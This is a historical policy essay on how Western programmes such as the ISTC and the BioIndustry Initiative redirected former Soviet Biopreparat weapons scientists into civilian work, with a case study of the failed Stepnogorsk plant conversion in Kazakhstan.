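# Redirecting Soviet Biopreparat scientists into civilian biotechnology, and what the case shows for AI expertise

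## What was Biopreparat, and why did its collapse cause alarm?

Biopreparat was a Soviet state organisation that made vaccines, antibiotics and other medicines, and also ran much of the country's biological weapons programme. The government created it in 1973–74, soon after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and used the medical work to hide the military work. When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, the money for weapons stopped. Thousands of scientists and technicians lost their jobs or most of their pay, and some of them knew how to turn a disease into a weapon.

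Western governments, led by the United States, responded by paying these people to do civilian research. This is called redirection, and it aims to keep former weapons scientists from selling or using their weapons skills. It is separate from conversion, which means turning a weapons plant or institute into a civilian one, because a government can convert a building and still lose track of the people who worked in it.

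### How a drug company hid a weapons programme

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the end of the 1960s the programme had stagnated. Soviet biology as a whole was also in poor shape. Until 1964 the state had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had banned the teaching of genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), wanted the country to catch up with the West in genetic engineering. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that Ovchinnikov saw weapons as the quickest way to get money for this. Ovchinnikov is said to have remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists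 whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had won over the leadership, and several thought he had no personal interest in weapons.

Soviet civilian biotechnology and the new weapons programme grew out of the same lobbying. A secret edict of 1971 prioritised biotechnology for military use and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, promoted the same science in medicine, farming and industry.

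The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, in April 1972, between the two edicts. The convention has no verification provisions, so inspectors had no right to check whether members complied. It also allows research on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as vaccines. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), explains that this permission is hard to police because biotechnology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and weapons uses. Equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and research on how to treat an infection can help someone who wants to cause one.

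A vaccine company was thus a nearly ideal cover. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, so one more organisation in it looked unremarkable. Biopreparat officially belonged to that industry but took its orders from the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence.

Soviet officials called the cover story for each secret activity a "legend". If an outsider learned that an institute was handling a dangerous virus, the legend was that it was developing a vaccine. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, adds that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the purpose of their own work. One institute director told Smithson (1999), for *Toxic Archipelago*, a Washington think tank study, that it took about two years to realise that the research was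 part of a weapons project.

But Biopreparat also did real medical work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, about half the staff worked on new weapons and half on cures and antidotes, and by the 1980s the organisation was responsible for most Soviet biotechnological production, including one of the largest antibiotics industries in the world. Many of its staff were therefore already developing drugs before anyone proposed moving them into that work.

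The West learned the size of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's first deputy director, reached the United States in 1992. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop.

### What belonged to Biopreparat and what did not

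Biopreparat was the largest of the networks in the complex, and Western money later reached only some of them.

The Ministry of Defence had four or five institutes of its own, depending on the source, with about 15,000 employees. According to *Building a Forward Line of Defense*, by Luongo, Averre and colleagues, the ministry was Biopreparat's main customer, and its institutes handled some work that the military probably thought too sensitive for Biopreparat. These institutes stayed closed to Western visitors after 1992. The Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate programme against livestock and crops, with about 10,000 people in six laboratories. Smaller groups worked in the Academy of Sciences and the KGB, the security service.

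The anti-plague institutes are the hardest to classify. They belonged to the Ministry of Health and were meant to protect the population from plague and other dangerous infections, partly by sending expeditions to study outbreaks among wild animals. During the 1960s they also took the lead in defending the country against biological attack. Zilinskas judges that they played a minor part in the offensive programme. They had orders to tell Biopreparat and the military about any especially virulent microbes they found, and from 1983 to 1990 the anti-plague institute in Volgograd collaborated closely with two Biopreparat institutes on weapons research. Most of their scientists who contributed to the weapons programme seem not to have known they were doing so.

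Nearly everything outsiders know about the complex comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Work was tightly compartmentalized, and nobody from the military side has given a truthful account. Descriptions of the other networks, and figures for their staff, are therefore less reliable.

### How many people, and how many dangerous ones

Published head counts for the Soviet programme range from about 25,000 to 70,000, in large part because they measure different things. The highest comes from Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, and one of the lower ones comes from *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, given to a congressional committee in 1999.

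| Number | Who it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | Scientists and technicians in weapons-related work across all state bodies | Alibek, as reported in Issues in Science and Technology |
| 65,000 | The whole complex | Smithson |
| 60,000 | The whole complex, about 50 institutes | Alibek, as reported by GAO |
| 40,000 | All Biopreparat staff | Smithson; Luongo and colleagues |
| 32,000 | Biopreparat staff at 40 facilities | Alibek |
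| 25,000–32,000 | Staff of 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, with another 10,000 or so in Defence Ministry laboratories | Federation of American Scientists |
| 9,000 | Biopreparat's scientists and engineers | Smithson |
| 1,000–2,000 | Scientists expert in deadly pathogens | Federation of American Scientists |

These sources are less independent than they look, because Alibek supplied the figures of 70,000, 60,000 and 32,000, and his memoir was Smithson's main source for describing the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) notes that some American experts have challenged Alibek's assertions. It also cites Smithson but spreads the 9,000 scientists across Biopreparat and four military institutes, whereas Smithson puts them all in Biopreparat. A cautious estimate is that the complex employed several tens of thousands of people,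 more than half of them in Biopreparat, and most of them technicians and support staff.

A government worried about the spread of weapons needs to know how many people could help someone else build one, rather than how many staff there were in total. Estimates of that number differ by a factor of 250. Alibek said publicly that roughly 100 people could make a biological weapon from beginning to end. Russia and its Western partners founded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in 1992 to fund civilian research by former weapons scientists. An ISTC official told GAO that as many as 5,000 senior scientists posed a significant risk and that another 10,000 people had relevant skills. Glenn Schweitzer, the ISTC's first executive director, put the number at about 25,000.

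Alibek's figure of 100 is probably too narrow for the purpose, because a state that wants a weapon can hire several people who each know a part instead of one who can do everything. Tucker points out in Issues in Science and Technology that technicians also picked up sensitive knowledge, so doctorates are not a good guide either. The figure of 25,000 must include a great many people whose knowledge would have been of little use without colleagues and equipment. No public source establishes where the real figure lies between the two.

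### The money runs out

Weapons scientists had been privileged. Smithson reports that staff at the weapons institutes earned about 25 per cent more than the average Soviet citizen, and that those who handled dangerous pathogens earned about double. They also had subsidised housing and access to the best shops and health care. Yeltsin's 1992 order ended the work that had brought them these benefits, when the Russian state could pay for very little.

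The best-known figures come from the State Research Center for Applied Microbiology at Obolensk, near Moscow, one of Biopreparat's main institutes. Its officials told GAO that its operating budget fell from about $25 million in 1991 to about $2.5 million in 1999, and that the purchasing power of its scientists' salaries fell by more than 75 per cent. Senior scientists whom GAO met at six institutes said they earned between $40 and $80 a month. Smithson reports a smaller fall in Obolensk's funding, fourfold over the decade, but that figure covers only government support. Obolensk's scientists also went without their government salaries for months in the autumn of 1999, and unpaid staff at another institute in the Moscow area worked through a winter in unheated laboratories.

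Staff numbers also fell between 1990 and 1999. Obolensk went from 3,000 people to 1,200. Vector, the virology institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, went from 4,000 to 2,000, and the immunology institute at Lyubuchany went from 480 to 120.

By 1996 Obolensk had lost 54 per cent of its staff but only 28 per cent of its scientists with doctorates, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Institute officials told GAO that they had let administrative and technical staff go to keep their senior scientists. As a result, many of the people who most worried Western governments still worked at the institutes, earning $40 to $80 a month.

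### Four feared outcomes

GAO described the danger in April 2000. Its account comes down to four things that could go wrong:

1. Experts might emigrate to a country that wanted biological weapons and was willing to pay for help.
2. An institute might take on weapons work for a foreign customer, in which case nobody would have to leave Russia. Officials at three of the six institutes that GAO visited said that they had turned down approaches about questionable dual-use research.
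3. Someone might steal or sell pathogens. Vector held one of the world's two authorised stocks of smallpox virus, and its collection ran to more than 15,000 viral strains. GAO also worried about accidents, since safety and security had decayed along with everything else.
4. Russia might revive its own programme from the people and buildings that it had kept. The term for this is reconstitution.

Expertise proliferation, the spread of weapons know-how to other states or groups, covers the first two. In the 1990s most people called it "brain drain". That phrase suggests emigration, but know-how can also spread through training, advice and contract work. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* says it is poorly understood how such knowledge passes between groups.

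Rebuilding the Soviet programme looked plausible because most of its leaders were still in place. The generals who had directed it now ran Russia's much smaller military programme, which Russia described as defensive. Yuri Kalinin, who took charge of Biopreparat in 1979, still ran it twenty years later.

Claims about the size of these dangers warrant some caution. Much of GAO's evidence came from State and Defense Department officials when the executive branch was planning to raise spending on the problem from about $20 million over six years to about $220 million over five. Some of the evidence was also classified. But GAO staff visited the institutes and saw the poverty and the intact laboratories themselves, so those two findings do not depend on intelligence reports.

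The four fears also need different remedies. Paying an institute to keep its best scientists makes them less likely to emigrate, but it also keeps together the team that Russia would need for reconstitution.

### Why these skills had civilian buyers

A designer of nuclear warheads has very few possible employers, nearly all of them governments. In January 1992, Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the Senate that nearly a million former Soviet citizens took part in producing nuclear weapons but only one or two thousand had the skills to design them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*. Physicists can retrain, but there is no commercial market for warheads or for most of the special knowledge that goes into them.

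Biopreparat's biologists could grow microbes, alter genes, develop vaccines, test drugs in animals and run a production plant, skills that drug companies, universities and farm laboratories hire for. Smithson reports that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States and Europe by 1995. Forty scientists from a genetics institute in Novosibirsk reportedly left together for a pharmaceutical company in Brazil.

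Demand for these skills was much weaker inside Russia. Smithson was told that engineers who left the weapons institutes found work with biotechnology companies around Moscow, while scientists ended up in banks or the computer industry. Demand from the world's drug companies was not much help to someone who lived in a Russian science town in 1995 and did not want to leave it. Redirection programmes set out to fill the gap between world and local demand.

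The wide civilian market also misled Western governments for a while. Since every country has microbiologists, officials assumed that expertise in biological weapons was already widespread, and they favoured nuclear scientists when they began giving out research grants. They were confusing general biology with weapons-specific know-how, the skills that a weapon needs and that ordinary civilian biotechnology does not teach. Gates had seen the difference by 1992, when he told Congress that he was particularly concerned about "bioweaponeers" whose skills had no civilian counterpart, as Tucker notes in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of Biopreparat's senior scientists had both kinds of skill. A vaccine company would pay them for their general biology, but they could still sell their weapons skills to someone else.

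## How did Western programmes pay weapons biologists to do civilian work?

Western governments mostly paid scientists by the day for research they proposed themselves and did at their old institutes. The main channel was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which got most of its money from the United States, the European Union and Japan. The Russian parliament initially resisted the centre, and it made its first grants only in 1994. A sister centre in Kyiv began similar work in 1995.

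Little of the early money went to biologists. Officials favoured nuclear scientists. The Congressional Research Service points out that it also took time to find suitable American counterparts for the Russian biologists, because the United States had shut its own biological weapons programme under President Nixon. In 1997 the Defense Department started eight pilot projects at Vector and Obolensk. Seven succeeded, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013), a study by a US scientific advisory body. Late that year the US government decided to spend much more, because Iran and other countries had stepped up their attempts to recruit from the institutes.

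### The path of an ISTC grant

The fullest account of the procedure is in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). It covers the State Department's grants to nuclear, chemical and missile specialists as well as biologists. Together with GAO's report of the year before, it gives these steps:

1. A team of scientists wrote a proposal, and their institute sent it to their own government. The government had to approve the project and certify which members of the team had weapons expertise.
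2. The ISTC checked that the proposal included a work plan and sent it to the funding governments, which each made their own selection.
3. In Washington, officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments checked the proposal for conflicts with US policy and for possible use in weapons. Outside scientists judged the research itself.
4. The institute's officials pledged that it would do no offensive weapons research and would not work with terrorist groups or with countries that the United States suspected of seeking such weapons.
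5. The ISTC's governing board, on which funders and recipient countries sat, approved the project. ISTC staff then settled the work plan and budget with the team.
6. The scientists recorded their days on timesheets, and the institute sent in a financial report every quarter. Once ISTC staff had checked it, the centre paid each person directly, tax free, into a personal bank account.
7. A Western collaborator from a government agency or company followed the research. ISTC staff also spent at least one day at the institute during the project, interviewing scientists in private and comparing timesheets with the accounts.
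8. The ISTC required a final audit of every project before it paid the institute for overheads such as heat and electricity. Overheads could not exceed 10 per cent of the project's cost.

Before the March 2001 board meeting, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31. It favoured good science and teams with many senior weapons scientists. Unlike an ordinary research council, it would also fund a weaker project at an institute that particularly worried it, partly to buy access to that institute.

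Some proposals were easy to judge for weapons uses. Reviewers rejected a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, since it could also launch several warheads. Biology was harder because so much of it is dual-use. An interagency group chaired by the State Department met monthly to coordinate the biological projects, and it could reject proposals or require changes. Reviews often took many months, which officials blamed on a growing number of proposals and too few people to read them.

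The United States normally turned down teams in which fewer than half the members were senior weapons scientists. The State Department could not verify anyone's weapons experience itself, so it relied on the scientists' own governments.

The State Department told Congress that a breach of the pledge would immediately affect US aid. The pledge bound only the institutes that took American money. The three institutes that had turned down foreign approaches cited the pledge as their reason.

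Paying scientists directly was probably the best part of the design. It kept the money away from institute directors, who might have spent it on something else, and it made the grants attractive to scientists. In 2001 a senior scientist received $20 to $22 for each day on a project, while the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day.

The Western collaborator was both a scientific partner and an informal inspector. Collaborators typically met the project manager at least once a year and kept in touch by email. For the most sensitive research, on dangerous pathogens, the Defense Department wanted an American scientist to live and work at the institute, but Russia had not yet agreed to this when GAO reported on the plan in 2000. GAO said each resident scientist would cost about $250,000 a year, and that the residencies might eventually take up half of the department's budget for collaborative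 research.

Auditors from the US Defense Department examined 84 ISTC and Kyiv projects in 1999 and 2000, and took technical experts to 44 of them. Most of the problems they found were with timekeeping. Some scientists had charged for the days in the work plan instead of the days they had worked, although they usually said they had worked more. At one Russian institute, scientists on two projects could not show that they had worked the time they charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute fixed the problem. GAO reviewed 35 projects itself and found that the centres were following their own rules.

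These checks traced money well but were weaker at monitoring people, partly because the institutes got 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. The checks also did not cover anything a scientist did outside the project.

### What the other channels bought

From 1997 US agencies could also run partner projects, which they chose and funded while the ISTC handled payments, customs and audits. Companies could do the same. Hollon's *From Russia, with Labs* lists Bayer and BASF among the centre's clients. By March 2001 private firms had put $5.7 million into projects at the Moscow centre, about 2 per cent of the total.

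The Department of Agriculture joined in 1998 to work on animal and plant diseases, and the Department of Health and Human Services followed in 1999 with projects on tuberculosis, hepatitis, HIV and other public health problems. The State Department funded both. According to the National Academies' *Bioengagement Programs Financed by the United States Government*, the money covered scientists' project salaries, travel, and limited amounts of equipment and reagents. One fairly typical health project ran from October 2002 to February 2007 on a budget of $351,320. Vector and a Moscow institute that sets standards for medicines used the money to develop reference blood samples so that Russian laboratories could check the quality of their hepatitis B tests.

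The Defense Department was acting more in its own interest. It paid for research on dangerous pathogens because it thought former Soviet scientists knew things that would help defend Americans. Its projects cost an average of about $700,000 each, including management and the American participants. The department also paid for fences, alarms and safer laboratories through the ISTC, which protected pathogens but did not move scientists into civilian work.

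The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, begun in 1994, aimed to develop commercial products. An American national laboratory managed each project, usually with a US company as partner, and the Russian institute received a fixed price for specified results. Unlike the ISTC, the programme did not pay scientists directly until November 1999. GAO found that most of the money was spent in the United States, with 51 per cent going to the national laboratories and 12 per cent to support for American industry. The institutes received about 37 per cent. Congress then capped the laboratories' share at 35 per cent. None of the biotechnology projects had yet led to a commercial product.

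The BioIndustry Initiative was a response to the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. Congress added $30 million to an emergency spending bill to expand work with former weapons biologists and convert their production sites, and the State Department started the initiative in 2002. It aimed to turn former weapons plants to lasting commercial use and to speed up drug and vaccine development through American-Russian partnerships. An early contract, which the department valued at $1.7 million, linked the ISTC with a medical technology centre in Boston.

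Of all the channels, the initiative came closest to conversion. Unlike a research grant, it could pay for a business plan, patent work, staff training or a product launch. It also brought laboratories and plants up to international standards, including Good Manufacturing Practice, the quality rules that a drug factory must meet to sell in regulated markets. According to the National Research Council, the US government also guaranteed Russian bank loans to small biotechnology firms.

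The table shows what US agencies had funded in Russia through the ISTC by 2012, based on figures the centre gave to the National Research Council.

| Who paid | What the money was for | Amount | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department, regular ISTC grants | Research in biotechnology, medicine and farming | $32.7 million | 146 |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Research on dangerous pathogens; laboratory security | $36.5 million | 28 |
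| Health and Human Services | Public health research | $30.7 million | 59 |
| Agriculture | Animal and plant disease research | $23.3 million | 50 |
| BioIndustry Initiative | Plant conversion; drug and vaccine development | $12.5 million | 20 |
| Energy | Research with commercial partners | $8.8 million | 13 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Environmental research | $6.8 million | 24 |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | Military-sponsored research | $3.7 million | 13 |
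| Total | | $155.0 million | 353 |

The Energy Department's figure is low because the department ran many projects outside the ISTC. Including those, it spent $40–45 million on more than 100 bioscience projects in Russia.

Like the State Department, the European Union and Japan paid for research grants through the ISTC, and each funder chose its own projects. By March 2001 the European Union had paid $98.3 million for ISTC projects and Japan $36.4 million, compared with $126.6 million from the United States. Those figures cover weapons scientists in every field, and the American share was higher in biology. By 2012 the ISTC had counted $234 million of life-science projects, from all funders and in all the countries it served. The $155 million of American funding in the table is about two thirds of that total, without counting any American projects outside Russia.

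Direct aid from individual European states was small, at about half a million dollars a year when Luongo and colleagues wrote in the early 2000s. Britain supported the ISTC as a member of the European Union and also had its own biological programme. This programme was broader than a scheme for paying scientists, and its stated aims in the UK government's *Global Threat Reduction Programme* included strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and securing biological materials.

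### The budgets before and after 2000

The United States allocated roughly $20 million in 1994–1999. About $8.5 million went through the ISTC to 61 biotechnology projects, and the Energy Department provided $11.7 million for 53 more. In fiscal 1999 alone, the government set aside about $1.4 billion to defend Americans against biological attack.

GAO reported that the two programmes had funded more than 2,200 people. About 745 of them were senior weapons scientists on ISTC projects, who spent an average of 174 days on the work. Another 910 were junior scientists and support staff on those projects. Senior scientists made up 45 per cent of the ISTC biology teams, a little under the half that reviewers wanted, though the United States made exceptions for projects it funded jointly with others.

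About half of the $220 million planned for 2000–2004 was meant for civilian research. The rest included $36 million for research on dangerous pathogens, $40 million for security and safety at the institutes, and $39 million for dismantling facilities if Russia agreed.

There seems to be no public total for what the government then spent, but partial figures exist. The Congressional Research Service's yearly figures add up to about $49 million for the health, agriculture and environment agencies in fiscal 2000–2002. The emergency bill added $30 million, bringing the three-year total to $79 million, compared with the roughly $66 million that an even pace would have put into civilian research. That total excludes ordinary ISTC grants and Energy Department spending. Luongo and colleagues put all US biological programmes in the former Soviet Union at just under $100 million a year by about 2004.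 The five-year total may well have passed $220 million.

Even so, biology remained a small part of the effort. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2005) reports that total US spending on the Soviet weapons legacy exceeded $900 million a year, most of it from the Energy and Defense Departments.

US appropriations are also a poor measure of how much money reached Russian laboratories. The health department received $34.8 million in fiscal 1999–2002 but had put only $30.7 million into Russian projects through the ISTC by 2012. Some of its money went to other former Soviet states, and for 1999 Congress had restricted half of the funds for Russia.

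The Defense Department's figures are the most confusing. Its biological programme cost more than $430 million across six countries in fiscal 1998–2007, according to the National Research Council's *The Biological Threat Reduction Program of the Department of Defense* (2007), but the largest share went on laboratory safety, security and disease surveillance. For Russia alone, the council's 2013 study gives more than $200 million in one chapter and $71.2 million by 2011 in an appendix based on information from the department's threat reduction agency. The study does not reconcile the two figures, and neither measures pay for scientists.

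By 2012, the ISTC had counted about 10,000 biological specialists on its projects, more than 7,000 of them in Russia. Former Biopreparat institutes were the main recipients of American biotechnology grants there. The State Department was spending about $20 million a year on biosecurity work in Russia in 2006, but in 2012 it spent less than $1 million on new projects.

### How far the money went

The figures for 1994–1999 allow a rough estimate of how many of the right people the programmes reached, and at what price.

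The 745 senior scientists who received ISTC grants were about 15 per cent of the ISTC official's estimate of 5,000. If Schweitzer's estimate of 25,000 people who posed a risk is right, they were only 3 per cent, although that estimate may include junior staff. At least 15 nonmilitary institutes had received nothing from the ISTC, and the Defence Ministry's institutes had not applied.

The cost per person takes a few more steps:

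- GAO's 37 per cent is an average for the Energy Department's whole programme, which was mainly nuclear. If it held for biotechnology too, about $4.3 million of the $11.7 million reached the institutes.
- Adding the ISTC's $8.5 million gives $12.8 million.
- Dividing by 2,200 people gives about $5,800 each over six years, or a little under $1,000 a year.

The figure of 2,200 is doubtful. It appears to be the sum of 1,655 people on ISTC projects and 570 on Energy Department projects, but the two programmes shared ten institutes, so GAO may have counted some people twice. If all 570 also had ISTC grants, the amount per person rises to about $7,800. GAO also gives 1,655 both as the number of people the ISTC funded in 1999 and as the number on its US-funded projects over all six years. If 1,655 is the figure for 1999 alone, more people shared the money and each got less on average.

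The $5,800 also had to cover equipment, travel and overheads, so not all of it was pay. But the programmes were spending about as much on each participant as a well-paid senior scientist earned from the institute, which at $80 a month came to $5,760 over six years.

At $20 to $22 a day, a scientist earned about $3,500 to $3,800 for 174 days of work. Earning that much on an institute salary of $40 to $80 a month would have taken roughly three and a half to eight years. This comparison is approximate because the daily rate dates from 2001 and covers all weapons fields, but the gap would remain large even if the rate were off by a good deal. The money was substantial for the scientists the programmes reached, and the small total budget mattered mainly because it left so many others out.

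### A grant was not a new job

Most grants paid for part of a scientist's time, and the rules allowed scientists to keep their regular jobs. GAO does not say over what period the senior biologists worked their 174 days. It was probably the life of a project, since most of those GAO met spent between a quarter and three quarters of the year on ISTC work.

Figures for the following year, which cover all weapons fields and both science centres, show that many scientists had little project work. Of 6,544 senior scientists on US-funded projects in 2000, nearly half worked 50 days or fewer, and three quarters worked 100 days or fewer. Only 207, about 3 per cent, worked 200 days or more, which was close to a full-time civilian job for as long as the project lasted. A scientist who worked 40 days earned a welcome supplement but still depended on the institute for the rest of the year.

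A grant left the scientist in the same institute, under the same director, and needing to find more money when the project finished. A new civilian job would have provided an employer that could pay a salary from sales or other steady income after the foreign grant ended, and perhaps different colleagues and a different building. The programmes kept scientists in place partly on purpose. Grants were quick and required nobody to move, and directors told GAO that the grants were crucial to their budgets and helped them keep their core scientific staff.

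Jobs were much harder to create. According to the National Research Council, the United States Industry Coalition, an association of companies that worked with the Energy Department's programme, reported that its biological projects had created more than 700 sustained jobs. The coalition had an interest in a high number, and the figure does not show how many of the jobs went to former weapons scientists. The department spent $40–45 million on biosciences in Russia, which works out to roughly $60,000 of public money per job, about ten times the $5,800 per participant in the 1990s. The comparison is loose because some of the jobs were outside Russia and private investors also contributed. Still, it helps to explain why the programmes could pay thousands of people for some of their time but find lasting work for far fewer.

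Some Americans preferred to bring the scientists to the United States. A 1992 law allowed 750 Soviet weapons scientists to immigrate, and a 2001 Senate bill proposed raising the limit to 950. Opponents replied, correctly, that it cost less to employ a scientist in the former Soviet Union, at $20 a day.

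## Could the weapons plants survive as commercial manufacturers?

Biopreparat's factories were the obvious places to create lasting civilian jobs. Many of the factories that had always made drugs were still in business in 2003. But Stepnogorsk, a huge anthrax plant in northern Kazakhstan, tried to become a drug company in 1993 and stopped production two years later. The United States then paid to dismantle it.

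### A factory that had never had to sell anything

*Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) gives the fullest account of the Stepnogorsk plant. Construction began in 1982 under the cover of Progress, a civilian factory that made animal feed supplements, herbicides and ethanol. Progress also supplied the weapons plant with heat and electricity. The Soviet state had hidden wartime weapons capacity in civilian factories since the late 1950s, at Berdsk and Omutninsk in Russia, but Stepnogorsk was a separate and much more specialised site.

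In peacetime the plant's staff developed and tested production methods. Mass production would start only if the country mobilised for total war, so the plant never ran at full capacity. By 1991 it employed about 800 people in 25 buildings, some of them underground bunkers, spread over two square kilometres.

The plant had also made a few civilian products, including a tuberculosis vaccine. In 1989 the Soviet authorities decided to switch some of its lines to human insulin, but the country broke up before they could do it. Moscow then stopped funding the plant. Kazakhstan's new government inherited a plant it knew little about, because the managers had always answered to Moscow. Its health ministry began planning a conversion in 1991 but made no progress because it lacked expertise.

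### Biomedpreparat and its American partner

In early 1993 the government turned the plant into a joint-stock company, Biomedpreparat, and set up a National Center for Biotechnology to run Biomedpreparat, Progress and other institutes. Biomedpreparat asked a Moscow design institute to plan equipment for making insulin and an antibiotic called roseofungin. But the products it actually made were simpler. It made disposable syringes and other plastic goods, and later the nutrient media in which laboratories grow microbes.

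Even these cost too much to compete, because the price of each syringe had to help pay for a very large site and workforce. The Kazakh government contributed about $1 million in 1993–94, or roughly $600 a year for each of the 800 people who had worked there in 1991, before any spending on heating or equipment.

American help came through Cooperative Threat Reduction, the US effort to secure or dismantle the Soviet weapons legacy. In 1994 the two governments agreed to put $15 million into industrial cooperation. The agreement led to Kamed-Resources, a joint venture between Biomedpreparat and the American firm Allen & Associates International, set up to make vitamins, antibiotics and other medicines at Stepnogorsk. The US government provided $2.8 million of the venture's $5.8 million in funding, and the American partner provided the rest.

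The Pharma Letter, a trade publication, reported that Allen & Associates and a larger American company, ICN Pharmaceuticals, planned to invest $3 million and employ 250 people. ICN hoped to sell about $60 million of medicines a year in Kazakhstan, including finished products made elsewhere. Bozheyeva and colleagues name only Allen & Associates as the American partner, so ICN may have dropped out.

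The venture soon failed, mainly because Biomedpreparat had not paid its utility bills. The supplier, probably Progress next door, cut off service, and Kamed-Resources could not operate without it. The partners had also signed contracts before properly vetting each other, and they worked together badly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"* attributes the failure to mismanagement and poor infrastructure.

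Most of this account comes from interviews with specialists at the National Center for Biotechnology, whose director general, Gennadiy Lepyoshkin, had been deputy director of the weapons plant. The American partner might assign blame differently. But the unpaid bills are hard to dismiss, and checking Biomedpreparat's accounts before signing would probably have revealed the problem.

### From conversion to demolition

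Between 1993 and 1995 the Kazakh government paid just enough to keep the buildings from ruin. Biomedpreparat owed money to its workers, the state and its energy suppliers, and it sold unused equipment to pay part of the debt. In 1995 the government stopped funding the conversion. The company halted production, switched off the power, laid off some staff and sent others on forced leave. A government committee reviewed the situation in June 1996 and drafted a decree, but it had no effect.

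By then American officials were more interested in removing the equipment that could still make weapons. They proposed this in March 1996, while also discussing civilian uses for whatever was left, and the two countries signed a dismantling contract that December. Civilian uses got much less of the money after that. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Kazakhstan Biological Chronology* (2009) notes, in an entry for 2001, that US law prohibited Cooperative Threat Reduction from funding economic conversion, so the programme could pay to strip a factory but not to re-equip it.

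GAO reported in April 2000 that the dismantling would cost $4 million and was on course to finish in May. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, work on three buildings lasted until September, and other equipment still had to be removed after that. Officials at the site asked for up to $10 million more to destroy the production facility completely. In 2006 the US Defense Department dismantled two more buildings, including the main production hall.

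An American team inspected the site in 1997 to see whether it could make medicines. The team concluded that this would take a large investment, because the buildings did not meet international quality standards for drugs. Without that investment, the buildings were suitable only for products that do not need sterile conditions, such as ethanol or biological insecticides.

Biomedpreparat did not close. After a presidential edict of June 1997 on small business, it turned its divisions into separate small firms, which it hoped would earn enough to pay wages and taxes again. They set up in vacant space around Stepnogorsk to save money. Bozheyeva and colleagues list seven of them in 1998:

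| Firm | Business | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Biogal | Probiotics | 52 |
| Plimed | Disposable syringes | 31 |
| Media | Nutrient media | 10 |
| Biotim | Pharmaceutical tablets | 7 |
| Tulpar | Farm products | 5 |
| Biotrade | Sale of unused equipment and materials | 5 |
| Bioaz | Making and distributing medicines | 3 |
| Total | | 113 |

The total is about a seventh of the 1991 workforce. Only Biogal and Media, which together employed 62 people, clearly needed staff who knew how to work with microbes. Biotrade earned its income by selling off what remained of the old plant.

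Syringes were the longest-lasting product line, although the National Center could not at first afford the fairly cheap equipment it needed to sterilize them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Biomedpreparat was still making syringes some years later, along with "ferment preparations", which are probably enzymes. In 2006, 13 years after the company first set out to make antibiotics, the government approved a plan under which its facilities might make 50 types of product, including antibiotics and vitamins.

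A laboratory did better than the factory. In 1998 the United States spent $750,000 equipping a Laboratory for Ecological Monitoring to measure contamination at the site. *A Conversion Program Success Story*, a 2005 conference abstract by Kalmykov, describes a new organisation, probably grown out of that laboratory, in which former weapons staff sold environmental and analytical services with help from the State Department and the US Environmental Protection Agency. The title may overstate the success, since the abstract also says that the company was having difficulty deciding which products and services to offer. Still, the company could sell its staff's skills directly, without the expense of heating a weapons factory.

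### Where the biotechnologists went

By 1999 Biomedpreparat had lost 500 of the 700 biotechnologists it employed in 1992. The 700 must have included engineers and technicians as well as scientists, because the plant had only about 100 researchers in 1991, and 17 people with doctorates.

A few of those who left found work in Stepnogorsk at the Institute of Pharmaceutical Biotechnology, a state body the government had created from part of the old complex. Most joined commercial organisations or moved to Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and other former Soviet states. Bozheyeva and colleagues identify nobody who went to work on weapons abroad, but they do not say how many went to each destination, and probably nobody kept track of all 500.

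Unlike the Russian institutes, which had mostly shed support staff, Stepnogorsk generally lost its accomplished specialists, because they were confident of finding work elsewhere. Each departure made it harder to run a drug company on the site. Leaving may have worked out reasonably well for the specialists themselves, and some presumably found ordinary civilian jobs without help from a conversion programme.

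### Why valuable skills did not make a viable plant

A drug company can hire a fermentation expert without taking on the expert's old factory. An investor in Stepnogorsk had to take on the factory too, and most of the business's problems came from it.

The site's most basic problem was its size. Its designers had built it for wartime output, when unit cost would not matter. A civilian owner had to maintain, heat and power buildings that it could not fill, and it could not cover these costs without charging more than customers would pay. This led fairly directly to the failure of Kamed-Resources.

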